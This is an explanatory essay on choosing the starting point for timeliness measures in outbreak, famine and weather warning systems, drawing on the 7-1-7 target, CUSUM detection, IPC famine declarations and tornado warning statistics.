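Case counts and temperatures fluctuate, so they can cross a threshold by chance and then fall back. WHO's *Epidemiological data analysis for the early warning alert and response network (EWARN)* (2019), a handbook for surveillance in humanitarian emergencies, cautions that most alerts may turn out not to be outbreaks. Counts can rise because a clinic sends several reports at once, the case definition has changed, or more people have access to health care.

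A first-crossing rule starts the clock the first time a quantity passes the threshold. A sustained-crossing rule starts it only if the quantity stays above the threshold for some minimum time. Suppose a country has 100 districts without an outbreak, and their weekly counts are independent and follow a bell curve. If the threshold is two standard deviations above the average, each count has a 2.3% chance of passing it, so there would be about 118 false crossings a year on average. Requiring two high weeks in a row would reduce that to about three. Real counts would produce more than three, because one high week often makes the next more likely, but the rule would still remove many false alarms.

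The disadvantage of requiring a sustained crossing is the wait. In the malaria example, a two-week rule is met only on 30 April, when the second week above 50 ends. If the clock starts at the beginning of the run, on 23 April, the delay is still 9 days, but for 7 of them nobody could have known that the crossing would last. If it starts on 30 April, the delay is 2 days. During the extra week, a disease that doubles weekly doubles again, while a hazard that doubles once a year grows very little, so sustained crossing suits gradual hazards better than fast outbreaks.

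Petchetti and Visioni (2026), in *Classifying detectability and time of emergence across different Stratospheric Aerosol Injection strategies*, compare two such rules. They used simulations of five strategies for cooling the planet with reflective particles in the stratosphere from 2035. They trained a statistical model to identify the strategy from a year's climate data, and examined when it became reliable. Their "naive" emergence year is the first in which the model's accuracy, averaged over five years, passes 50%, compared with 20% for guessing. Their run-based year is the first of two consecutive years in which the unaveraged accuracy passes a level they calculated by shuffling the strategy labels 10,000 times. They required two years because runs that long appeared in at most 5% of the shuffled results.

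| Climate data used | Naive year | Run-based year |
|---|---|---|
| Global and regional | 2043 | 2043 |
| Regional only | 2044 | 2045 |
| Global only | 2047 | 2049 |
| Regional rain and snow | 2051 | 2055 |
| Regional temperature | 2053 | 2050 |

The choice of rule matters less when the signal is stronger. Both rules give the same year with the best data, but they differ by three or four years in the last two rows, which also failed the study's overall significance test. For regional temperature, the run-based year is earlier, which is possible because the two rules also use different levels and only the naive one averages the data. Rain and snow in one North Pacific region passed the level but never for two years in a row, so that series has no run-based year.

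Petchetti and Visioni acknowledge that the run-based year depends on the settings they chose. Changing one setting, which controls how closely the statistical model fits its training data, moved the year for regional data from 2045 to 2039 or 2051, even though the simulated climate was the same.

*Limited impact of Greenland meltwater on abruptness and reversibility* (2025), which simulates the weakening of a major system of Atlantic currents, uses a still stricter rule. It defines the year of emergence as the first year from which the difference between two sets of simulations stays statistically significant. Modellers can apply this rule because they have the whole simulated future, but on the day a count crosses the threshold, a health office doesn't know whether it will stay high.

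Averaging over a longer period also filters out brief crossings, and the choice of period can determine whether a clock has started. According to Inside Climate News' *New Climate Reports Show 'Unprecedented Run of Global Heat'*, 2023 to 2025 was the first three-year period to average more than 1.5°C above pre-industrial temperatures. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, the UN's climate science body, uses a 20-year average, by which the world has not yet reached 1.5°C. According to EU Reporter, more than 70 scientists estimated in an annual review that human-caused warming was 1.37°C in 2025 and would pass 1.5°C in about four years. If a government promised to act at 1.5°C without specifying the averaging period, it could already be late or still have years left.

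### Objections to a chosen level

Somebody has to choose the threshold, even though it can look like a measurement. *Score-based generative emulation of impact-relevant Earth system model outputs* (2025) calls its own definition of time of emergence "somewhat arbitrary". *Spatial emergence of acceleration in global warming* (2026) dates when warming began to speed up in each part of the world, using probability thresholds of 50% and 90%. At 90%, the dates are later and fewer places have one.

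Supporters of thresholds can accept that the exact number is partly arbitrary. Somebody has to decide when a rise in malaria deserves an investigation, even if nobody is timing the response, and it is better to decide before an outbreak than afterwards, when everyone knows which number would let the response meet its target. This is the best argument for the 7-1-7 Alliance's advice to use the first threshold that should trigger an investigation. The clock then starts when the health office already has a duty to investigate. When a country has several thresholds, the advice also stops assessors from choosing a later one to make the response look faster.

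An alert threshold also has the advantage of starting the clock without anyone having to declare an outbreak. *Finding Outbreaks Faster* (Tollast, 2018) reports on a meeting of people who worked in 16 countries and territories and defined an outbreak in widely different ways. Some regions required an epidemiologist to visit before anyone could declare one, and participants also discussed political obstacles and economic pressures. One participant suggested defining an outbreak separately from an early warning alert.

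Another objection is that growth below the threshold doesn't count. In the malaria example, cases rose by almost half between the first week and the second, and the district had 62 cases before the week in which the outbreak "emerged". A district with 49 cases every week would have 2,548 in a year without ever starting the clock. If 49 cases a week is normal there, the district has a serious malaria problem, but detection speed is the wrong way to measure it. If 10 is normal, the threshold is too high and should be lower. Both answers are reasonable for malaria, where years of counts show what is normal, but they are weaker for a new hazard, because nobody yet knows how much harm it does below the threshold.

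The most serious problem is that whoever sets the threshold can influence the score. A higher threshold can turn a fail into a pass, as in the malaria example, and means fewer investigations, so a busy health office has two reasons to want one. A national body could set the threshold instead, though a ministry that reports its own results to donors has some of the same incentives. The 7-1-7 Alliance's *7-1-7 Digital Toolkit* asks for a short written explanation of each milestone date and recommends using the results for learning rather than punishment. These measures make it less tempting to manipulate a date, but they don't prevent a country from setting a high threshold. Publishing the weekly counts is a more direct safeguard, because anyone who doubts the threshold can then recalculate the delay with a different one.

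## Starting the clock at the first signal or at confirmation

The true origin and a threshold crossing are facts about the hazard, while the first signal and official confirmation depend on what people knew about it. However, a record can count as the first signal even if nobody understood it at the time.

### Why each date has supporters

People who favour starting the clock at the first signal want to judge responders on the information they had. Once a nurse has written down a suspicion or an analyst has sent a warning, the institution can act, so any time it spends waiting for proof is part of the delay. A clock that starts at confirmation leaves that time out, so an office that spends two months confirming an outbreak and one day responding gets the same score as an office that spends one day on each.

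WHO's handbook for emergencies warns that most alerts may come to nothing, and people who favour confirmation say the same of first signals. A ministry that closed markets after every rumour would do a lot of harm, and the public would soon stop listening to it. A confirmation date is also public and easy to check, while the first signal may be a line in a log book that investigators find months later. For AI, the equivalent date is when a developer formally determines that a model has a dangerous capability.

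How many false alarms an institution should accept depends on what it would do about them. Suppose an early response costs *C* and prevents a loss of *L* if the hazard is real, and the probability that the hazard is real is *p*. Responding is worthwhile on average if

*p* × *L* > *C*

If a response costs $1 million and would prevent $20 million of harm, it is worth making as long as more than one signal in 20 is real. So a response can be worthwhile even when most signals are false. The high rate of false signals is a good reason not to close markets on a rumour, but it shouldn't prevent an inquiry, which costs little. It seems fair to start the clock for the inquiry at the first signal, even if the expensive measures have to wait for confirmation.

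### Where the wait for the laboratory goes

The 7-1-7 target counts a recorded suspicion as detection, so its notification clock in effect starts at the first signal, and the wait for laboratory results is part of the early response. In countries that report only confirmed cases, that wait comes before detection.

Suppose a patient falls ill with Ebola on day 0. A clinician suspects it and sends a sample on day 3, and the laboratory reports a positive result to the clinic and the health office on day 8.

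| Reporting rule and what the clinic does | Detection delay | Notification delay | Interval that includes the five-day wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suspected cases are reportable, and the clinic calls the health office on day 3 | 3 days | 0 days | Early response |
| Suspected cases are reportable, but the clinic only sends the sample | 3 days | 5 days | Notification |
| Only confirmed cases are reportable | 8 days | 0 days | Detection |

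The second row follows the 7-1-7 Alliance's guide, which dates notification to the arrival of the laboratory result if nobody told the health authorities about the suspected case before then. Only the first row can meet the full target. The failure in the second row shows a mistake by the clinic, which should have called the health authorities about the suspected case. In the third row, a ministry that looked only at the eight-day detection delay might decide to train clinicians to recognise Ebola, although this clinician recognised it on day 3. The ministry would do better to change its reporting rule.

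### Two rulings on unread information

An earlier FAQ from the 7-1-7 Alliance sets the detection date for a news article as the day an analyst notices it, but for a database alert as the day the data arrived. In the FAQ's two examples, the analyst notices each signal two days after it arrives, so the delay counts towards detection time for the article and notification time for the database alert.

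The choice of interval matters because the limit is seven days for detection and only one for notification. Suppose each outbreak emerged three days before the information arrived, and each analyst took two days to notice the information and told the health office that same day. The news outbreak has a detection delay of five days and a notification delay of zero, so it meets both limits. The database outbreak has a detection delay of three days and a notification delay of two, so it misses the notification limit.

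The difference is defensible because an article, unlike a count above an alert level, still needs someone to judge whether it describes an outbreak. That argument is weaker if the scanning software also flags likely outbreaks, because a flagged article has been through a first check but can still be unread.

The Alliance's other guidance doesn't fully settle the question. Its milestone guide lists an event "detected by a media scanning system" as an example of a first record, which suggests 4 January. The guide's malaria example dates detection to the day the district added up its data and recorded that the count had passed the threshold. If nobody did that until 6 February, that would be the detection date. But the guide's measles example dates detection to the analyst's record, as the earlier FAQ does for news. The Alliance's current FAQ includes neither ruling. A strict first-signal clock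 would start on the 4th in both cases, since either record could have prompted an inquiry.

### The trade-off between false alarms and delay

Statisticians have a precise way to describe the choice between acting early and waiting for firm evidence. In 1954 E. S. Page introduced CUSUM (cumulative sum), a procedure that adds up evidence across observations and raises an alarm when the total is high enough.

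Xie, Zou and colleagues (2021), in *Sequential (Quickest) Change Detection*, set out how it works. Let *f*₀ be the probability distribution of the observations in normal times and *f*₁ the distribution after the change. Each observation *X*ₙ gets a score,

ℓ(*X*ₙ) = log( *f*₁(*X*ₙ) / *f*₀(*X*ₙ) )

which is positive if the observation is more probable after the change than before it. The procedure keeps a running total,

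*W*ₙ = max(0, *W*ₙ₋₁ + ℓ(*X*ₙ)), starting from *W*₀ = 0

and raises the alarm when *W*ₙ first reaches a chosen alarm level, *b*. The total can't fall below zero, so a long quiet period doesn't build up a deficit that would hide a later rise.

Suppose a district measures its weekly cases in standard deviations above the usual average, and the counts follow a bell curve. If the procedure is looking for a rise of one standard deviation, the score is simply *X* − 0.5. Here are ten invented weeks with an alarm level of 5:

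| Week | Cases above normal (standard deviations) | Score | Running total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −0.4 | −0.9 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.9 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| 3 | 0.2 | −0.3 | 0.1 |
| 4 | −0.3 | −0.8 | 0 |
| 5 | 1.4 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| 6 | 0.8 | 0.3 | 1.2 |
| 7 | 1.9 | 1.4 | 2.6 |
| 8 | 1.1 | 0.6 | 3.2 |
| 9 | 1.7 | 1.2 | 4.4 |
| 10 | 1.3 | 0.8 | 5.2 |

The alarm comes in week 10. No single week reached two standard deviations above normal, so a threshold at that level would never have started the clock. The total last rose above zero in week 5, so that is the best estimate of when the rise began. But it had also risen above zero in week 2 and then fallen back to zero. An office that wanted to respond in week 5 would probably have had to respond in week 2 as well.

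A lower alarm level shortens the delay but causes more false alarms. In a simulation by Xie and colleagues, the average rises by a tenth of a standard deviation at observation 500. The procedure detects this change 60 observations after it occurs when the alarm level is 2, but gives a false alarm at observation 112 when the level is 1.

After a change, the total rises by an average of *D* per observation, where *D* is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how different the new distribution is from the old one. If the alarm level is the natural logarithm of *A*, false alarms come at most once every *A* observations on average. The delay is then roughly

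delay ≈ *b*/*D* = log(*A*)/*D*

*Beyond boundaries* (2024), a review of Gary Lorden's work, describes his 1971 proof that, to a first approximation, no other procedure with the same false alarm rate can improve on this worst-case average delay as false alarms become very rare.

For a rise of δ standard deviations, *D* = δ²/2. In the district above, δ is 1 and the alarm level is 5, so the delay should be about 5/0.5 = 10 weeks. The statistical software company JMP gives a more exact average of 10.4 for a chart with these settings, and a false alarm every 465 observations, or about nine years of weekly data. One hundred districts would have about 11 false alarms a year, compared with about 118 if the clock started at any week two standard deviations above normal.

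The same chart takes much longer to detect small rises. The last column of the table below gives the delay for a Shewhart chart, an older method that compares each observation with a fixed limit and does not use earlier ones.

| Size of the rise (standard deviations) | Average delay with CUSUM | Average delay with a Shewhart chart |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10.4 weeks | 44 weeks |
| 0.75 | 17 weeks | 82 weeks |
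| 0.5 | 38 weeks | 155 weeks |
| 0.25 | 139 weeks | 281 weeks |

When the rise is half a standard deviation, the average score is zero, so the total can reach 5 only by chance. A health office could look for smaller rises by subtracting less than 0.5 each week, but it would then react more slowly to large ones (Bourazas, 2026, *Statistical Process Control*).

Under the formula, an office has to wait about log(10)/*D* weeks longer to make false alarms ten times rarer. The extra wait is less than 5 weeks for a rise of one standard deviation, but about 460 weeks, or nearly nine years, for a rise of a tenth of a standard deviation.

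A gradual hazard is faint at first and then grows. Liang, Tartakovsky and Veeravalli (2021), in *Quickest Change Detection with Non-Stationary Post-Change Observations*, extended the theory to changes of this kind. The delay is roughly the time it takes for the accumulated evidence to reach the alarm level. If average cases rise by *r* standard deviations every week, the expected evidence from week *i* is (*ri*)²/2, which adds up to about *r*²*n*³/6 after *n* weeks. Setting this equal to *b* gives

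*n* ≈ (6*b*/*r*²)^(1/3)

| Rise per week (standard deviations) | Approximate delay with *b* = 5 | Total rise by the alarm (standard deviations) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 14 weeks | 1.4 |
| 0.01 | 67 weeks | 0.67 |
| 0.001 | 311 weeks | 0.31 |

These delays assume a procedure that knows the growth rate in advance, so a real office would take longer. At a rise of 0.01 a week, the first 20 weeks provide less than 3% of the evidence needed for an alarm. A high count in week 20 would look almost the same as one in a district where nothing had changed, so calling it the first signal would be hard to defend. An advantage of slower growth is that the hazard is smaller when the alarm comes.

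### Warnings and declarations of famine

Famine develops over months, and the agencies that monitor it publish dated warnings. On their main scale, the Integrated Food Security Phase Classification (IPC), an area is in famine (Phase 5) when at least a fifth of households have an extreme lack of food, at least 30% of young children are acutely malnourished, and at least 2 people in every 10,000 die each day. Famine therefore can't be fully confirmed until many people are already dying.

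The United Nations declared famine in two areas of southern Somalia on 20 July 2011. *2011 famine in South Somalia* lists the warnings that came before the declaration. Nur, Busili and colleagues, who wrote the paper, belonged to the UN-managed unit that issued many of these warnings together with FEWS NET, a US-funded famine early warning network.

| Date | Warning | Time before the declaration |
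|---|---|---|
| August 2010 | Poor rains could reverse the gains from a good season | About 11 months |
| 2 November 2010 | Early support for livelihoods could reduce the effects of the expected drought | 260 days |
| 26 January 2011 | Crops have failed, and people and livestock face a severe water crisis | 175 days |
| 21 March 2011 | Extreme food insecurity is likely | 121 days |
| 7 June 2011 | Households face moderate to extreme food insecurity | 43 days |

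Suppose an aid agency expanded its work on 1 August 2011. Its response time is 12 days measured from the declaration, 133 days from the March alert and 272 days from the November alert.

Some of these warnings deserved a stronger response than others. In August 2010 Somalia had just had an exceptionally good season and the number of people short of food was falling, so a donor could reasonably have waited. By late January 2011 the crops had failed. In March there was a specific warning of famine, according to FEWS NET's *When early warning is not enough* (2012). It is hard to argue that donors lacked information after that.

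The famine had probably begun some time before the declaration. Surveys in July found 6.12 deaths per 10,000 people a day among riverside farmers in Lower Shabelle, three times the famine threshold, and those deaths had occurred over an earlier period. Aid did not expand until the declaration, which ENN's *The 2011 famine in Somalia* describes as by definition too late. PreventionWeb's *A dangerous delay*, a summary of a briefing on the crisis, advises acting on early warnings without waiting for certainty.

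Waiting for proof was only one reason for the delay. Local militias had forced international organisations out of parts of southern Somalia in 2009, and insecurity still limited aid after the declaration. A clock started at the first signal includes delays from these obstacles as well as any hesitation by donors. But Nur and colleagues report that the declaration brought in significant assistance that had been hard to secure before, so at least some donors were treating confirmation as the start of their response.

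The same gap appeared in Sudan in 2025. ReliefWeb's *Sudan Food Security Alert September 2025* (2025) stated that famine was possibly under way in El Fasher, a besieged town in Darfur. Analysts called it "possible" because an independent committee must review the evidence before anyone can announce an official IPC famine classification. In March, aid workers had found acute malnutrition in 38% of young children in the town's informal camps for displaced people. The analysts also relied on surveys of people who had escaped and on satellite images of growing graveyards.

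The Rapid Support Forces, the paramilitary group besieging El Fasher, captured the town on 26 October, and at least 82,000 people fled, according to FEWS NET's *Famine (IPC Phase 5) is underway in Al-Fasher and Kadugli* (2025). IFPRI's *IPC famine and food insecurity spread in Sudan as humanitarian crisis worsens* (2025) dates the new IPC analysis, which confirmed the famine, to 3 November. A clock that started at confirmation would therefore have started eight days after the town fell, when many of the people who needed food had already left or died.

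Even a clock that starts at confirmation has two possible start dates. According to IPC's *Sudan* (2025), the November analysis classified El Fasher and another besieged town, Kadugli, as in famine as of September. Assessors could start the clock in September, when the conditions existed, or in November, when the finding became public. People outside the review could act on the official finding only in November, so a confirmation clock should use the publication date.

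If the clock starts at confirmation, it may never start in some places. The IPC judged conditions in Dilling, a third besieged town, to be similar to those in Kadugli, but it had too little data to classify them. In August 2025, a committee confirmed famine in Gaza Governorate. It found conditions in North Gaza similar or worse, but recommended against classifying that area because evidence was limited (IPC, *Famine Review Committee*, 2025). This is a serious weakness of confirmation, since the worst conditions are often in places that surveyors can't reach. Cuts in aid are making it worse. An official at the UN's food agency warns in *UN warns famine risks rising as hunger hotspots increase* (Schoenthaler, 2026) that the cuts are undermining the collection of data on hunger.

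Official confirmation doesn't end all disputes either. The Israeli defence body that coordinates aid to Gaza rejected the finding of famine and called its sources partial and unreliable, according to 6abc's *Famine determined in parts of Gaza, 500,000 experiencing 'catastrophic' hunger*. But supporters of confirmation are right that the date the committee published its finding is easy to check.

Gaza also shows why it is difficult to count false alarms. In March 2024 the IPC warned that famine was imminent. More aid then arrived between May and August that year, and the IPC did not find famine until August 2025, according to CSIS's *Tracking Gaza’s Descent into Famine*. If the extra aid prevented a famine, the 2024 warning was correct and useful, even though it might look false to someone who compares only the forecast with the outcome. An estimate of false alarms will be too high if it includes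 warnings that people acted on successfully.

Agencies face this choice again in Sudan. On 12 October 2026 the IPC warned of a growing risk of famine in parts of Darfur and Kordofan, according to a WHO release on allAfrica (2026). IRC's *War and El Niño-driven drought deplete food stocks* reports that child malnutrition in two camps was already above the famine threshold. A donor who times its response from the first signal would start the clock no later than that alert, while one who waits for confirmation would not start it until there was a finding of famine.

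### The problem of hindsight

The main objection to starting the clock at the first signal is that important warnings, such as those before the Somali famine, are easier to pick out once the outcome is known. Roberta Wohlstetter's *Pearl Harbor: Warning and Decision* (1962) is the classic account of this problem. It examines why the United States failed to anticipate Japan's attack in December 1941. American officials had a great deal of relevant intelligence, including decoded Japanese diplomatic messages, but they had far more irrelevant or contradictory material, some of which pointed to attacks elsewhere. It became clear which messages mattered only after the attack.

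The psychologist Baruch Fischhoff tested this effect in experiments published in 1975. Participants read about an unfamiliar event, such as a nineteenth-century war between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal, and estimated how probable each of several outcomes had been. Participants who were told that a particular outcome had occurred rated it more probable than those who were not told the result. The effect remained when Fischhoff asked participants to answer as if they did not know the outcome.

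Investigators know that the outbreak happened, so they are likely to overestimate how alarming the early records looked. They may then date the first signal too early and blame people for missing something that was unremarkable at the time. In the ten-week example, someone who has seen week 10 will notice the high count in week 5 and may forget the one in week 2.

The best reply is to judge signals by rules written beforehand. The 7-1-7 target already partly does this, because a recorded suspicion counts as detection only if it meets the country's existing definition of a reportable case. For famine, donors could agree that the clock starts with the first joint alert that names famine as a likely outcome. By FEWS NET's account, that rule would have started the clock for Somalia in March 2011 rather than August 2010. Before relying on the rule, donors could estimate its false alarm rate by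 applying it to every alert from the previous ten years and counting how often it would have started a clock when no famine followed.

If nobody wrote a rule in time, investigators can reduce hindsight bias by looking at everything the institution received in the same period. A clinic's report of unexplained deaths should have stood out if it was the only one the clinic sent that year. But if the clinic sent 40 similar reports and 39 came to nothing, there is much less reason to start the clock at the one that preceded an outbreak.

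A written rule only works for signals that somebody thought to describe, which limits its use for a new disease. Health authorities can partly solve this with general rules. The 7-1-7 Alliance counts a cluster of illness from an unknown cause as detected if it meets the reporting guidelines, so unexplained deaths can start the notification clock before anyone suspects a particular virus. This is relevant to the signals before the 2026 Ebola declaration. With a broader rule, however, health workers will have to investigate more clusters that turn out to be harmless.

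## Using several clocks, or measuring something other than days

San Francisco declared a state of emergency over COVID-19 on 25 February 2020. That was 57 days after ProMED, an online service for outbreak reports, posted an alert about the disease, but nine days before the city's health department announced its first confirmed cases. *One Health timeliness metrics to track and evaluate outbreak response reporting* (Fieldhouse, Randhawa and colleagues, 2022) gives both dates. Either figure alone would be misleading, because the city was slow by the first clock and early by the second.

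Examples like this support the view that no single time zero should decide whether a response was fast enough. The case is strongest for gradual hazards, because assessors can reasonably choose different thresholds. In the imaginary malaria outbreak, a donor who sees only that the district missed the seven-day limit can't know that the result depended on the alert level.

### Recording every milestone

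One alternative is to record many dates and report the time between each pair. Ending Pandemics, a US non-profit, began with six milestones, and participants at a 2018 meeting in Salzburg, Austria, added laboratory confirmation and the end of the outbreak, as Tollast reports. According to Salzburg Global Seminar's *New Timeliness Metrics Seek to Improve Pandemic Preparedness* (2020), experts at a second meeting in late 2019 extended the system to animals and the environment. This approach, which treats the health of people, animals and ecosystems as connected, is called One Health. The list now has 11 milestones:

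| Milestone | What happens on that date | What the time leading up to it isolates |
|---|---|---|
| Predict | Someone issues a valid alert of a possible outbreak | (no earlier milestone) |
| Prevent | Officials step up surveillance because of the alert | Delay in acting on a forecast |
| Start | The earliest linked patient or animal falls ill or dies | How far ahead the forecast came |
| Detect | Someone observes or suspects illness, death or circulation of the disease | Unseen spread |
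| Notify | The relevant authority receives an official report | Slow or reluctant reporting |
| Verify | Investigators confirm the outbreak | Delay in sending a team to check |
| Diagnostic test | A laboratory confirms the cause | Sample transport and laboratory capacity |
| Respond | An intervention begins | Shortages of money, staff or supplies |
| Communicate | Officials inform the public | Reluctance to make an announcement |
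| End | An authority declares the outbreak over | How well control worked, and the disease's natural course |
| After-action review | The sectors involved review the response together | Delay in learning from it |

Eleven dates give 55 possible intervals, and the milestones don't always occur in this order. Fieldhouse and colleagues looked for these dates in 1,014 reports of outbreaks that involved more than human health alone. The median time from notification to the diagnostic test was −1 day, so authorities typically received the official report a day after the laboratory result. The researchers suspect that investigators were reluctant to report an outbreak without proof. A single count from start to response would include this wait without showing where it occurred.

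Officials can use an interval to decide what to fix. In Nigeria, only four laboratories could test for yellow fever, and many samples had to go to Côte d'Ivoire. The country's disease control agency identified the problem from its timeliness data and added three laboratories, according to the health security website Prevent Epidemics.

However, a short interval doesn't always indicate good performance. Fieldhouse, Nakiire and colleagues (2025) examined 81 outbreaks in Uganda in *An analysis of One Health timeliness metrics across multisectoral public health emergencies*. For three yellow fever outbreaks, the median time from notification to laboratory confirmation was 0 days because the earliest recorded notification in each case was the laboratory's announcement of its positive result.

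Adding milestones also doesn't settle when an outbreak began. In the review of 1,014 reports, the median time from start to detection was 0 days, largely because of how the two were defined. The start was the earliest linked patient's first symptoms, and a patient's first symptoms could also count as detection. As a result, the interval that should have measured unseen spread was often zero by definition.

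In September 2026 the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) published the *One Health Timeliness Analysis (OHTA) Toolkit*, a version of the 7-1-7 method for outbreaks that involve several sectors. The toolkit has separate dates of emergence for people, domestic animals, wildlife and the environment. It also has a clock that runs from the first detection in any sector until two or more sectors know of the event.

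Suppose bird flu kills wild birds on 1 March and a ranger records the deaths on 3 March. Chickens fall ill on 10 March and a vet records this on 11 March. A farmer falls ill on 20 March and a clinic records the case on 22 March. The detection delays are two days for wildlife, one day for poultry and two days for people, so detection looks fast in every sector. But if staff in the three sectors first spoke to each other on 22 March, the health office heard of the virus 19 days after the ranger did, a delay that only a clock covering several sectors shows.

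The main problem with a long list is that people don't record all the dates. Fieldhouse, Nakiire and colleagues (2024), in *How feasible or useful are timeliness metrics*, checked the records of 82 outbreaks in Uganda. The table shows how often they found a specific date, alongside the figures from the worldwide review.

| Milestone | Worldwide review | Uganda |
|---|---|---|
| Predict | 5% | 11% |
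| Prevent | 1% | 2% |
| Start | 41% | 65% |
| Detect | 45% | 94% |
| After-action review | 0.5% | 1% |

Even the Ugandan figures make performance look somewhat better than it was, because the researchers left out 47 other outbreaks with incomplete documentation. Ugandan officials told them that the metrics were useful but would mean more work for the people who report outbreaks. Several thought it impossible to date predictions and preventive action consistently.

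### Giving the delay as a range

An assessor who can't settle on one starting date can report the earliest and latest defensible ones. If these are *a* and *b*, and detection is on *t*_d, the delay is between *t*_d − *b* and *t*_d − *a*. The outbreak meets a 7-day limit if the longer delay is at most 7 days, and misses it if the shorter one is more than 7 days. Otherwise the result is undecided.

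For the Mubende outbreak, starting dates from 5 to 13 August give a delay of 35 to 43 days, so the response missed the limit whichever date is right. For the malaria district, alert levels of 50 and 100 give a delay of 2 to 9 days, so whether it met the limit is undecided.

Ranges can be much wider when data are monthly. In an example from CDC's toolkit, a country defines an outbreak of brucellosis, a livestock disease, as more than 100 cases in a month, and records 200. The toolkit dates emergence to the first day of that month, whereas the 7-1-7 Alliance's malaria example, which uses weekly data, dates it to the last day of the week. Suppose the month is June and officials add up the cases on 3 July. The delay is 32 days if emergence is dated to the first day of the month, as in CDC's example, and 3 days if it is dated to the last, following the Alliance's. If the cases were spread evenly,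 the country passed 100 on about 16 June, which makes the delay 17 days.

A range also lets analysts use imprecise records. In the review of 1,014 reports, 37% gave only a vague starting date, such as the week. An analyst who needs an exact day has to guess or leave these outbreaks out. With ranges, a ministry could report that of 20 outbreaks, 9 met the limit, 6 missed it and 5 could not be classified. Its true success rate would then be between 45% and 70%.

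Someone could abuse this method by stretching the range of possible start dates until a failure counts as undecided. Requiring evidence for both the earliest and latest dates would help. In Mubende, for example, nobody could defend 11 September as the latest possible start once investigators had found patients who fell ill in August.

### Measuring how much the hazard grew

Responders usually care about how large the problem has become, and days are only a stand-in for that. RISKSUR's *Timeliness* (2019), a glossary entry from a European project on animal disease surveillance, suggests counting the cases present when someone detects the disease. In *Evaluation of a multi-component early warning system for pastoralist populations in Doolo*, a study from Ethiopia, an aid worker similarly said the aim was to detect and respond to an outbreak before it outgrew the team's capacity.

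Size at detection has a large advantage for gradual hazards because nobody has to choose a starting date. If a team can isolate 20 patients, it matters whether there were 12 or 40 when the outbreak was detected, however long it took to reach that size. But the true size is hard to know on the day. Officials in Mubende knew of one suspected patient on 17 September 2022, but researchers later concluded that 19 probable cases had occurred before that patient was detected. The measure is also unfair to responders if contaminated food makes 200 people ill in one afternoon, since even immediate detection comes after they have fallen ill.

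Another option is to divide the delay by the doubling time. If a hazard grows from *q*₀ at time zero to *q*_d at detection, and doubles every *T* days, then

number of doublings = (*t*_d − *t*₀)/*T* = log₂(*q*_d/*q*₀)

A 60-day delay at a 30-day doubling time and a 6-day delay at a 3-day doubling time both span two doublings, so in each case the hazard is four times as large at detection as at time zero.

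| Delay | Doubling time | Doublings | Growth during the delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 days | 3 days | 2 | 4 times |
| 60 days | 30 days | 2 | 4 times |
| 7 days | 3 days | 2.3 | 5 times |
| 7 days | 30 days | 0.23 | 1.2 times |

The last two rows show that a flat seven-day limit lets a fast hazard grow fivefold but a slow one by only about 18%. dos S Ribeiro, van Roode and colleagues (2022) studied the response to MERS, a coronavirus disease, in *A framework for measuring timeliness in the outbreak response path*. They argue that what counts as timely depends on features of the disease, such as how easily it spreads and how severe it is.

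Counting doublings makes fast and slow hazards easier to compare, but it doesn't settle the choice of time zero. Two assessors whose thresholds differ by a factor of 4 will start the clock two doublings apart, whether that takes 6 days or 60. If the limit for responding is also two doublings, they will often disagree about who met it.

Delays of the same number of doublings can also lead to very different amounts of harm. Suppose new cases rise from 10 to 40 a day, or two doublings, before the response starts. About 130 people fall ill during that rise if cases double every 3 days, and about 1,300 if they double every 30 days. Doublings are therefore better for judging how much harder the hazard has become to control than for judging how much harm the delay allowed.

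The doubling time can be uncertain. In the malaria example, successive weekly counts give doubling times of 12.4, 6.5 and 7.3 days. The nine-day delay is then 0.7, 1.4 or 1.2 doublings, depending on which pair of weeks the assessor uses. Comparing the hazard's size at two dates avoids this problem and also works for hazards that don't grow exponentially.

### Counting back from the harm

Weather services measure tornado warning time back from the moment the tornado strikes. The official goal in the United States is an average of at least 13 minutes. The National Weather Service has consistently missed it since the 2011 fiscal year, according to *Independent Evaluation of the National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration's National Weather Service* (Bewley, Brinson and colleagues, 2025).

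The service divides each tornado's path into one-minute segments. The warning time for a segment is the time between the warning and the tornado's arrival there, and a segment without a warning counts as zero. The service averages the warning times of the segments for each tornado, then averages those results across all the tornadoes in the year.

Suppose a tornado lasts 10 minutes and forecasters issue a warning 2 minutes after it touches down. The first two one-minute segments count as zero and the other eight have warning times of 0 to 7 minutes, so the tornado's average warning time is 2.8 minutes, even though people at the start of its path had no warning. Details like this are easy to overlook, and Bewley and colleagues found that the definition of warning time the government gave the public was inaccurate.

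Counting missed tornadoes as zero stops forecasters from improving the average by leaving them out. Forecasters could still improve it by issuing more warnings on weaker evidence, so the service also aims to keep false alarms to no more than 71% of warnings. It issued 3,014 tornado warnings in 2025, according to a presentation by Graham (2026). If 71% had been false alarms, that would be about 2,140.

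Warning times may soon be much longer. The National Severe Storms Laboratory's *2025 in a Flash* (2026) describes a forecasting system that has given up to two hours' warning of tornadoes and that the weather service began using on a trial basis in 2025. Whether a warning is long enough depends on what people need to do with it. Thirteen minutes is enough to reach a basement but not to evacuate a hospital. An assessor should therefore subtract the time needed to act:

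margin = time of harm − time of warning − time needed to act

A health ministry that needs 30 days to organise vaccination and gets 20 days' warning has a margin of −10 days.

This clock requires a date for the harm, but not for the start of the hazard. Harm from a tornado can be dated to the minute, but for a hazard that does more and more damage over time, someone still has to choose a threshold. Graham, for example, credits forecasters with three days' warning of Hurricane Melissa's rapid intensification to Category 5, a threshold defined in advance by wind speed.

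Successful prevention also leaves no harm to count back from. Fieldhouse and colleagues' 2025 study describes a 2012 case in Bolivia, where trained staff found six dead howler monkeys near a wildlife sanctuary and tests showed yellow fever. The health ministry vaccinated people and controlled mosquitoes, and no human cases followed. The response was probably very good, but its warning time can't be calculated.

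### The case for one simple target

Supporters of the 7-1-7 target can accept many of these criticisms and still prefer it. Ministers can remember three numbers, and campaigners can use them to press governments for money. The 7-1-7 Alliance argues that one target for all diseases keeps attention on finding and removing bottlenecks. Where detection within seven days is rarely possible, officials can still look for ways to speed it up. Anyone who needs more detail can group the results by disease.

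A simple target is also more likely to produce usable records. *Adoption and use of the 7-1-7 target*, a study from South Sudan, found complete dates for seven of nine outbreaks after the country adopted the target, up from two of the nine earlier outbreaks that officials could assess. The comparison slightly favours the target, because officials had to reconstruct the earlier dates, some from as far back as 2013. It is still good evidence that officials will record four milestones, though the Ugandan records suggest that they won't record 11.

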